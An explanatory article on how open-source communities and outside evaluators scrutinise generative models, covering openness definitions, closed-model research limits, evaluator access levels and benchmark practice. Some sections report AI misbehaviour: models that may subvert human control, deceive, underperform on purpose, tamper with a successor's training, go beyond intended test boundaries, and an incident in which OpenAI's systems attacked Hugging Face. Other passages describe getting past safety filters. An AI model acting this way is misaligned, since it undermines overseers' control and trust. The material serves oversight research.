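# How open-source data science communities scrutinise large generative models

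## The communities, the models and the terms

Open-source data science communities are loose groups of people who build and test machine-learning systems and post their code, data and results for anyone to download and check. Since 2020 many of them have turned to large generative models, which write text or make pictures on request. A few companies built the best-known models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and outsiders can use those only through an app or a paid connection. Community members test these models from the outside and also build their own, partly to have models whose inner workings they can examine.

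### Who belongs to them

EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of hobbyists and researchers on the chat service Discord and later became a non-profit institute. BigScience was a research collaboration that ran in 2021 and 2022. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes very large datasets of captioned images. Hugging Face is a company, but much of the field posts its models and datasets on the company's website, the Hub, whose users form a community. Kaggle, which Google owns, hosts data science contests along with the datasets and code that people share around them. Members of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA run downloaded models on their own machines. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studies this forum. The EvalEval Coalition brings together researchers who work on how to evaluate AI. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is a non-profit lab with paid staff. It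 publishes the data and code behind its language models.

Only some of these people are volunteers. Batzner, Nelaturu and their co-authors on *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a paper on sharing test results, include staff of Stanford, Oxford, IBM, Cisco, Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, and only two list themselves as independent. Osborne (2025), in *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, attributes part of the growth of open-source AI to commercial activity. An outsider here means someone outside the company whose model is being tested. A Meta engineer does third-party evaluation when testing a Google model, but first-party evaluation when testing Meta's own Llama. Batzner and colleagues ask contributors to record which kind each evaluation was, because first-party and third-party testers have different incentives.

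### From GPT-3 to shared test records

In mid-2020 OpenAI began to offer GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), through a paid interface, but kept the model itself private. EleutherAI's founders set out to reproduce it in the open. They first assembled the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of mostly English training text from 22 sources, and published it at the end of that year. They then released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, all much smaller than GPT-3. They published GPT-NeoX-20B's training code and data along with the model, and Lee and colleagues trace the use of "open source" for this sort of model to that release.

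In July 2022, BigScience released BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. Hugging Face coordinated the project's more than one thousand researchers, and the French state lent a supercomputer. The same year, LAION released LAION-5B, a counterpart to the Pile for images. It lists the web addresses of nearly six billion images, each with a caption. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, trained it on parts of that list, so outsiders could look up the kind of material used.

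Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023 led large numbers of people to start working with downloadable models. Meta offered it to approved researchers, but within weeks copies were circulating freely. Hobbyists got it running on home computers, and r/LocalLLaMA was named after it. Mistral, Alibaba and others soon published downloadable models, mostly without the training data. By 2026 people had tested so many models in so many ways that keeping track of the results took substantial work. *Every Eval Ever* is meant to make this easier by providing a common format for test results and a public database to hold them. In May 2026 Batzner and colleagues counted more than 200,000 results in the database, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 different tests.

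### How a generative model works

A language model is a very large formula. Its *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers in that formula, often many billions of them, and training sets their values. The builder splits a huge collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Throughout the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. The builder periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*, and researchers can compare checkpoints to see when the model learned something. Further training on example conversations and people's ratings of answers turns this next-token predictor into an assistant. Image generators are trained on captioned pictures instead, commonly by removing artificial noise from them, but weights and checkpoints mean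 the same thing for these models.

Because the model gives a probability to each token, it also gives one to a whole passage. Researchers work with the logarithm, since the terms then simply add up:

log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term is the *log-probability* of one token given those before it. A token with probability 0.5 contributes about −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 about −4.6, so a total closer to zero means the model predicts the passage better. Training raises this total for the training texts. An unusually high total can therefore be a sign that the passage was among them, though stock phrases and simple sentences also score high in texts the model never saw.

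Once training is over, the company runs the model on its own servers. People use it by typing into an app, or by having their software send requests through an *API* (application programming interface). The system that answers them usually includes more than the language model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, list some of the other parts: hidden instructions placed before the user's message, output filters, web search, and the rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities. Someone who tests ChatGPT in a browser is therefore testing the whole product, which may contain more than one language model.

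The most common test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An *evaluation harness* is the software that gives the model the tasks, reads its answers and calculates the score. Harnesses differ in how they word the tasks and read the answers, and this can change the score considerably. Batzner and colleagues cite published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across school and professional subjects. The weights were identical, and the gap came from the harness. A score can also mislead because of *contamination*, where the test questions were already in the training data. The model may then be repeating an answer from that data, and outsiders can't easily rule this out without access to it.

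### Grades of openness

In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, classifies models by which of their three main components are released: training data, weights and code. The developer of a closed model releases none of them. An open-weight model comes with weights that people can download, run and adjust. Open-source AI, in the Initiative's sense, also includes the training code and either the data or a detailed account of it. Many researchers reserve "fully open" for releases that include the data itself, such as Ai2's OLMo. Closed models also vary in the access they allow, since some interfaces return a few log-probabilities with each answer and others return only text.

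Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, think any short scale of this kind loses too much information. They argue that openness has many components, each of which is a matter of degree. They judged 40 text generators and 6 image generators, all of which their makers called open, on 14 dimensions covering availability, documentation and access. Each judgement is open, partial or closed, worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and links to public evidence that anyone can contest. Their worked example compares BloomZ, a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions, with Meta's Llama 2. BigScience had published BloomZ's training code and described its data at length. Meta had published scripts for running Llama 2 and described its training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". It tuned the model on more than a million human comparisons of answers,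 which it did not release. Both models' weights were available, though users had to fill in a form to get Llama 2's.

Among the text generators, OLMo, BloomZ and AmberChat ranked near the top. Roughly the bottom third shared little besides their weights, and the models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked in the lower part of the list. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call the practice behind this *open-washing*, which means taking credit for openness while withholding the information that would expose a model to scientific and legal scrutiny. They point to a legal motive as well as publicity, because the draft of the European Union's AI Act that they read exempted models under open licences from some of its documentation duties.

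The 14 judgements are good evidence of what a company held back, but weaker evidence of why. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) also complain of open-washing, but they attribute part of the mislabelling to confusion, because developers apply software licences to weights, which are data. They cite a count in which about 65 per cent of models on the Hugging Face Hub had no licence, which looks more like carelessness than strategy. Totals also depend on the weighting. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse count all 14 dimensions equally and say that other weightings may suit other purposes. For example, someone looking for copyrighted books in the training data would have reason to give the training-data dimension more weight than most of the others.

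White and colleagues, several of whom work at the Linux Foundation, built their framework to assess separately which components a developer has released (completeness) and whether each has a licence free of restrictions (openness). They define three classes.

- **Open Model** (Class III) requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short documents describing the model and its data.
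- **Open Tooling** (Class II) adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data.
- **Open Science** (Class I) adds a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and intermediate checkpoints.

Developers classify their own models, and anyone may file a dispute. To qualify for a class, a release must contain every component the class requires. The Open Model class does not require training data, so a model can qualify while its data stays secret. For the datasets in the Open Science class, White and colleagues accept any licence or none, since most training text is under copyright and the developer has no right to license it.

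These schemes can diverge widely, as they do over BLOOM, whose licence forbids certain harmful uses. White and colleagues therefore class BLOOM as "source-available" rather than open, but they class EleutherAI's older GPT-J as open because it has a standard software licence. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse count the licence as one of 14 dimensions and find that BloomZ, whose weights carry the same kind of restriction, can substantially claim open-source status. A business deciding whether it may build on a model needs the licence test, but the component list matters more for scrutiny because a ban on harmful uses seldom stops anyone from reading the data.

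### Must open-source AI include its data?

The Open Source Initiative tried to settle the term in October 2024 with its Open Source AI Definition. For a system to qualify, its developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer must fully describe all the data and list what is public or for sale and where to get it. The developer may withhold data that it cannot lawfully share if the description is thorough.

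The Initiative defends this exception in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Laws that permit training on a text often do not permit distributing it, and hospitals cannot publish patient records. The Initiative argues that requiring developers to release all the data would limit open-source AI to a niche of systems that can be trained on open data alone. It also denies that training data is equivalent to source code. People who modify a finished model do not usually go back to the data, and the volunteers it consulted rated the training and data-processing code as more important than the data for making changes.

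That last argument concerns modifying a model. Many critics care more about studying one, and the Open Source Initiative grants that training data is important for that. The critics have the better case here, because even the most thorough description of the data cannot be searched for a particular test question or a particular person's photograph.

A data requirement has its own difficulty, though. If open-source status depends on the training data staying available, a model can lose that status years after release through no act of its makers. A thread on the Initiative's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, discussed this problem using EleutherAI's Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. At release they would have met almost any standard for open-source AI, but the site that hosted the Pile later stopped distributing it after a takedown request over alleged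 copyright violation. Unofficial copies remained, and EleutherAI would supply hashes (digital fingerprints of the files) on request. One participant asked how Pythia should now be classified.

The Open Source Initiative's test still excluded much of what companies called open. Five models passed its trial reviews, including Pythia, OLMo and Google's T5. Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and xAI's Grok failed, and the Initiative thought BLOOM would probably pass with a different licence. In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), the think tank Open Future considered the definition valuable mainly because it was clear about what does not count as open source AI.

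Other critics objected to having a separate definition at all. A year later, FOSS Force (2025), a free-software news site, interviewed two of them. Amanda Brock, head of the British group OpenUK, said the existing software definition already worked and that a new one was undermining it. She would define openness separately for software, data and weights. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition, said its AI counterpart was meant to reduce open-washing, but that open-washing was still the problem. The Initiative's own *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) concedes that many people still say "open source AI" when they mean open weights. It also rejects the idea of a spectrum, holding that a system either meets the threshold or does not. The argument continues, and in October 2026 the Initiative held the first of its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a series of meetings on the definition's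 future.

### What access each kind of evidence needs

How open a model has to be depends on what someone wants to learn. Michaelov and colleagues argue that a closed model is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, because one example proves it. Explaining the behaviour from the model's internal workings requires at least the weights, and sometimes the training data or code. The main kinds of outside evidence also differ in how open the model has to be.

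| Kind of evidence | What people do | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | Put fixed tasks to a model and score the answers | An API or the weights; some tasks also need log-probabilities |
| Public votes | Compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better | An API or the weights for both models |
| Statistical tests for training data | Look for signs that a model has met a text before | Usually log-probabilities, plus comparable texts known to be new to the model |
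| Dataset audits | Search and sample a dataset for its contents, sources, licences and harms | The dataset itself |
| Replications | Rerun a published test, or rebuild a model | For a rerun, the same model version and test settings; for a rebuild, data, code and computing power |
| Long-run records | Log results and incidents as models change | Repeated access to dated versions, or archived results |
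| Studies of the communities | Interview members, run surveys, read forums and code histories | Willing participants and public posts; no access to a model |

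## What outsiders cannot see or do with a closed model

Someone testing a closed model sends it text and gets text back, while the company keeps everything in between to itself. Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models undermine scientific claims meant to hold after the day of the test, such as the claim that a model can reliably solve a certain kind of problem, or that it does so because of how its builder trained it. They attribute this to three problems, which they call versioning, credit assignment and information restriction.

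### The versioning problem

A finding about GPT-4o will be useful next year only if the name still refers to the same system. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had three dated versions of GPT-4o, and the undated name could refer to a different version after each release. Companies don't always announce such changes, and some users may get them before others. A new version can also differ from the last in unexpected ways, even when the company has only added more training data of a similar kind. In one case, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

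Some products also adjust to a user's earlier conversations, so two people running the same test at the same time may be testing different things. Eventually the company retires each version. Both versions of GPT-3.5 from the prime-number test are gone, so nobody can now check that part of the result. Even a version that is still available may give different answers depending on the hardware, the software and how coarsely the company rounds the weights to save memory, details that companies rarely disclose.

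A company could fix most of the problem of closed models changing by letting people choose an exact version, keeping that version running for a reasonable time, and giving them reason to trust that it has not changed. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does this. A researcher working alone can report the version and the date, so readers at least know when not to expect the same behaviour. Downloaded weights largely avoid the problem because the file does not change, and anyone with enough storage can keep a copy in case the owner withdraws it.

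### The credit assignment problem

Outsiders who see only a chatbot's answers can't tell which of its abilities come from the language model and which come from the software around it. If a chatbot is good at arithmetic, its language model may have learned to add, or the surrounding software may have passed the sums to a calculator. Researchers have built a system that uses a calculator in this way, and it did better at sums than the language model on its own.

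A product's hidden instructions are harder to notice than its use of a calculator, and few companies publish any of theirs, though Anthropic does. Small changes in wording can alter a language model's answers considerably, so two products may get different scores because of instructions the tester never saw. Some APIs let users adjust the rule for picking tokens, but Michaelov and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer exactly repeatable output.

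Outsiders seem to have no reliable way to study a closed language model separately from what the company has built around it. Companies could make this possible by selling access to the bare model, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3, or by letting customers control everything around it. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it by itself.

### The information restriction problem

The third problem is that text output alone can't answer some questions, and this would be true even if a closed model never changed and had nothing wrapped around it. In one example from Michaelov and colleagues, Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model's predictions fit the physical world, a researcher compares the probabilities it gives to "leaves", which would be unusual but would work, and "water", which would not work. The model's own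 continuation may well be neither word, so the researcher can't make this comparison by reading it.

Tests of grammar often work the same way. The researcher makes one small error in a copy of a correct sentence and checks which version the model assigns a higher probability. With a closed model, the researcher has to ask the model which sentence is correct, which also tests its ability to answer questions about grammar. Larger and more heavily tuned models tend to be better at answering such questions, so this substitute test may make closed models look better at grammar than they are. Similarly, doctors using a closed model for diagnosis could ask how confident it is, but the percentage it writes isn't guaranteed to reflect the probabilities it computes.

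Some APIs return log-probabilities for the tokens the model generates. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, that returns them for words the user chooses. They also know of none that exposes its internal states, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer.

### What a closed model is good enough for

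Michaelov and colleagues sort research goals by how many of these problems obstruct them. They accept closed models for two purposes, showing that something is possible and producing candidate solutions to be checked later. Evaluating a closed model, meaning measuring what it does, is possible only in principle and requires a solution to versioning. Comparing it with other models also requires a solution to credit assignment, and explaining its behaviour from its outputs requires solutions to all three problems. Explaining its behaviour from its internal workings requires at least the weights. Open weights are enough for all the other goals.

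This scheme is more lenient than parts of their argument, where they say that the credit assignment problem threatens evaluation too. The two positions are consistent if testers evaluate the whole product. A tester can report how often ChatGPT gets a tax question right without knowing which component was responsible. They allow this, provided the version is stable and the tester doesn't try to explain why one product did better than another.

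The exceptions cover a good deal of what open communities do. One transcript of a chatbot giving dangerous instructions proves that it can give them, whatever the hidden prompt was and even if the company changes the model the next day. A thousand harmless replies don't prove that the next one will be harmless, so outsiders with only a text interface are better able to expose a fault than to confirm a company's claim that its model is safe. Checkable solutions are also exceptions, because a mathematician, for example, can verify a proof line by line without reproducing the session that generated it.

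Studies of products and their users are a third exception. Millions of people use ChatGPT with its hidden prompt and filters in place, so a psychologist who wants to know whether it changes people's opinions should test it that way. Michaelov and colleagues also include research on bias and deception in deployed chatbots in this exception. They ask researchers to say why they chose a closed model, and they warn that the results may not generalise far.

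They are stricter about performance. They argue that nobody should accept claims about a closed model's performance without evidence that the researcher has dealt with the three problems. Even if the best models are all closed, they say, reported performance alone is generally no reason to prefer one to an open-weight model. This is persuasive for research into why a model does well. It is less persuasive for someone who needs to know how capable the strongest available systems are this month, since a score with a date and version attached answers that question for a while. They partly concede this by accepting a closed model's score as an unstable upper limit against which to compare open ones.

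Cost is another objection to using open-weight models, because a large one needs expensive hardware and some expertise, while a closed model may be free to try. Michaelov and colleagues point to companies that host open-weight models cheaply. They also cite two publicly minded projects, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, that let researchers examine the internal states of widely used open-weight models without owning the hardware. They want reviewers to reject papers that draw conclusions from closed models without justifying them.

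### The missing access, item by item

Michaelov and colleagues write for scientists choosing a model to study. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) ask what a company could give to people testing its model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Together, the two papers cover most of what an ordinary outsider lacks.

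| What outsiders lack | What they cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run and keep a fixed copy, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, or separate it from the product around it |
| Internal states | Trace how the model reached an answer, or look inside it for signs of deception or deliberate underperformance |
| Log-probabilities | Measure confidence, compare answers of their own choosing, or run most statistical tests for training data |
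| Full reasoning text | Tell a refusal or a deliberately poor answer from real inability |
| System prompts and filter settings | Say whether a behaviour comes from the language model or the software around it |
| Training data | Check whether test questions were in it, or what dangerous material the model learned from |
| Old versions | Rerun a published test or measure how a model has changed |
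| Money and a large enough query allowance | Run enough trials to find rare behaviours or settle small differences |
| Legal permission | Try to defeat a safeguard without risking their account |

Testers who cannot obtain a closed model's log-probabilities need more queries to study its rare replies. If a model gives a certain harmful reply with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a reply that turns up once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 queries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With the log-probability of that exact reply, the tester could learn how likely it is from one query. The reduction is smaller for replies that the model could word in many ways, but Charnock and colleagues still expect log-probabilities to give more precise results from fewer samples. They also note that limits on how fast ordinary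 customers can send queries may prevent testers from getting statistically significant results.

A company may train its model to refuse requests about weapons and add separate filters to block whatever gets through. An outsider who receives a refusal learns little about what the model could do if somebody got past both. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training to refuse, and the ability to switch the filters off.

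### Terms of service, bans and the safe harbour

Outsiders can try to get past a closed model's safeguards, but the companies' rules make this risky. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, people who break or circumvent the company's rules and safeguards may lose access to its systems. Safety testers often try to circumvent safeguards as part of their work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, allows the company to warn, slow down, suspend or cut off users it suspects of a violation. The companies have good reason to watch for such behaviour, since a criminal looking for a way round a filter may send the same messages as a researcher testing it.

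A ban can also cut a person off from more than the model. In late November 2026 Google suspended a developer's account in a case involving Antigravity, its coding tool, and several developers began to wonder whether they should use Google's AI through their main accounts. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* that Google then changed the terms so that users who break Antigravity's rules lose only the tool and no longer risk their whole Google account, including Gmail. Google also clarified which outside tools and coding agents users may connect to Antigravity. The change followed a public outcry that involved Elon Musk and the head of Epic Games, and few suspended users could count on that kind of attention.

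In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers proposed a "safe harbour" for good-faith research on AI models. Companies would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts if they test models responsibly and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. An independent body such as a university could help decide who qualified. The proposal would let people use the access they already have without fear of losing it, but would not give them log-probabilities or weights. In their November 2026 policies, OpenAI and Anthropic still reserve the power to cut users off. OpenAI's new arrangements for outside testers that month were agreements with named organisations, which offer no protection to a hobbyist whose account has been closed.

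### "Appropriate" access under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than a safe harbour would, though only for evaluators a company brings in. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. The Code allows three standards of appropriateness (best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes) but does not specify what each involves. Charnock and colleagues propose a concrete level of access for each.

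- **Access Level 1** (best practice) lets evaluators query the model before release and read its reasoning. They also get checkpoints, a helpful-only version and the power to turn filters on and off. The company tells them the system prompt, the dangerous topics covered in the training data, and how its safeguards work and perform.
- **Access Level 2** (state of the art) adds log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its tokens, further training on the evaluators' own data, and the filters' verdicts on each message. The company also describes its internal tests in detail.
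- **Access Level 3** (more innovative) adds full access to the model's internal states and filters, along with a detailed breakdown of the training data and complete reports and transcripts of the company's own tests.

Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level for minor updates and low-risk models, the second for significant jumps in ability, and the third for still larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues keep that as the minimum for the first two levels and ask for more at the third. Companies had often given far less, and the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with so little time usually find only obvious weaknesses because they can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

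The mapping is their own reading of a vague text. They concede that companies may already give more access than the public record shows, and that meeting "best practice" may not be enough to comply with the Code. The second level also combines forms of access that companies had offered on separate occasions, such as log-probabilities and further training on custom data, both from OpenAI. This makes it plausible, as they argue, that every item is feasible, but it doesn't show that any company had offered them all together. They found no case of outside evaluators getting full access to a closed model's internals. Other groups have their own scales. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the four AI Assurance Levels drawn up by AVERI, which Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026.

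Most members of open communities fall below Level 1 in the classification by Charnock and colleagues. They have "no external access before deployment", so they test the product after its release, with its filters on and the usual query limits.

### Models that outsiders never meet

For a model that a company uses only internally, outsiders lack even that much. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues that internal use matters because some risks arise long before any release. For example, a model used inside a company might tamper with the training of its successor. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that such testing could not have caught an incident earlier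 in 2026 in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

A few outsiders had some access to internal models in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved which non-public information could be released, METR wrote a public report. Because the assessment covered each company as a whole and was not tied to the date of a product release, METR could examine systems that were not on sale.

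### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to host "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for a time. Anthropic pledged this first, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later by the research organisation GovAI with Charnock as lead author, recommends that assessments run continuously and cover how companies monitor and restrict the AI agents working for them. It also recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

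On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments differ considerably.

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. As it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it wants to know whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do it during internal use, and whether anyone reading their reasoning would notice.
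- **METR** examines misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, analyses model internals to monitor and debug training runs. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

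In some respects the programme goes well beyond what evaluators had a year earlier. Apollo's four months are many times the week allowed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Goodfire's work resembles the third of the access levels that Charnock and colleagues had called experimental in January. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls all four good choices, although he thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He also concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

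In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can use a handful of models, at least one of which is internal to OpenAI, and read their raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on any request for further access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx considers such conversations important because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards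 yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the whole pilot as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). The agreement is private, but in the part of the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promises Apollo selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and monitoring records for the first stage alone. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo is getting less than OpenAI announced. Nightingale's researchers think Apollo may be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

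### Who decides what gets published

Access of this kind helps the public only if evaluators can report what they find. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. The safeguards under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

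Companies have reason to worry about trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used log-probabilities to work out details of a closed model's size and design. They also warn that a leaked list of weaknesses in a company's filters would help attackers, and that a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Accidents happen even with honest testers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries in tests at two outside partners. Some such tests use weaker safeguards to measure what a model can do.

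Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle comparable risks routinely. Auditors read documents on site, use temporary accounts, and sign confidentiality agreements. A company can also let evaluators work on a model's internals through a restricted interface, so that the weights never leave its servers. Charnock and colleagues expect these methods to take up staff time, and they admit that some technical tools for private testing are still too slow or cumbersome to use widely. Similar tools can keep an evaluator's confidential material from the company. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff on a system in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

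Confidentiality is harder to settle when evaluators need the confidential information to judge a model's risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that companies can count some of this information as intellectual property, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also asked in September for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could exploit.

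The November agreements give OpenAI considerable influence over the published evidence. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions, but may not publish results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted version.

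The evaluators won the right to explain these limits. Apollo can say when OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that weakened a conclusion, and Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace but pays it nothing else. These terms make it harder for a company to pass off a restricted inspection as a thorough one, though readers still can't inspect the missing evidence.

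### What reaches the open communities

For people outside the four organisations, the main product of this work will be the reports. A report may alert them to a behaviour that they can look for in released models or try to recreate in open-weight ones. They can't rerun the tests on the same checkpoints, read the training records, or examine an internal model after an assessor has left. They may learn nothing about what assessors find in internal models.

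Transluce itself says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency, and it plans to keep supporting wider access for other researchers. Smaller disclosures can be useful to far more people. For example, Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's later release of data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from log-probabilities, so outsiders cannot compute it when an API returns only words.

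## Benchmark tests run through an interface

Outsiders can use an account and some code to run a benchmark test on a closed model, often for very little money. They can then compare their score with the one the company claims, but the comparison is only meaningful if they know how each side got its score.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a volunteer wants to check a company's claim that its new model scores 85 per cent on a multiple-choice exam of 12,000 questions. To save money, she draws 500 questions at random and records the random seed, a number that lets anyone draw the same 500. Taking the first 500 would be risky because many benchmark files are sorted by subject.

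The tester then decides what to send. The prompt might include a few solved examples and might tell the model to reason before answering. She also sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and the maximum length of a reply. If that limit is too low, a model that reasons at length will run out of space before it answers. She should settle all of this before she sees any scores, because trying ten prompts and reporting the best result overstates the model's ability. She also asks for a dated version of the model.

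A script sends each question to the API and saves the reply. Some requests will time out, and the model may refuse others. The tester needs a rule for both, since counting refusals as wrong gives a lower score than leaving them out. More code then extracts an answer from each reply. One reply may be just "C", while another discusses options A and B before settling on C, and a program that takes the first capital letter it finds will misread the second. Reading a few dozen replies by hand usually exposes such mistakes. For open-ended questions, many testers use a second language model as a judge, which adds its own errors and costs.

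Finally, she calculates the share of correct answers and its margin of error, and publishes the questions, prompts, settings, raw replies and scores. A critic who suspects a scoring mistake can then rescore the saved replies without paying for new ones.

### The main open harnesses

Few testers write all their test code themselves. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness is a large library of tests that people often run on models they have downloaded. Many of its multiple-choice tests compare the log-probabilities of the possible answers, but the library can also send prompts to an API and score the text that comes back.

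HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), whose team also runs the tests itself and publishes results for many models. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives every model the same simple prompts and publishes all the raw prompts and predictions, partly because companies had reported MMLU scores from non-standard prompts. Google, for example, had compared a Gemini Ultra score from an elaborate reasoning procedure with a GPT-4 score from a plain five-example prompt.

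A test in Inspect AI, from the UK AI Security Institute, consists of a dataset, a solver that works on each item, and a scorer. The solver can be an agent that uses tools over many steps, so Inspect suits tests in which a model has to write and run code or search for files.

The three harnesses also save their results differently. HELM spreads one run over several files, while lm-evaluation-harness writes a summary and, optionally, a file of individual answers. Inspect saves the settings, the solver's steps and the full transcripts in one log. Batzner and colleagues therefore had to write a separate converter from each harness to their common format.

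### How big a difference has to be

If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* randomly chosen questions right, the standard error of its score is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018

A model that gets 80 per cent of a sample of 500 questions right has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The usual 95 per cent margin is about twice that, so the model's score on the full exam would plausibly lie between 76.5 and 83.5 per cent. A volunteer checking a claim of 85 per cent would have some reason to doubt it.

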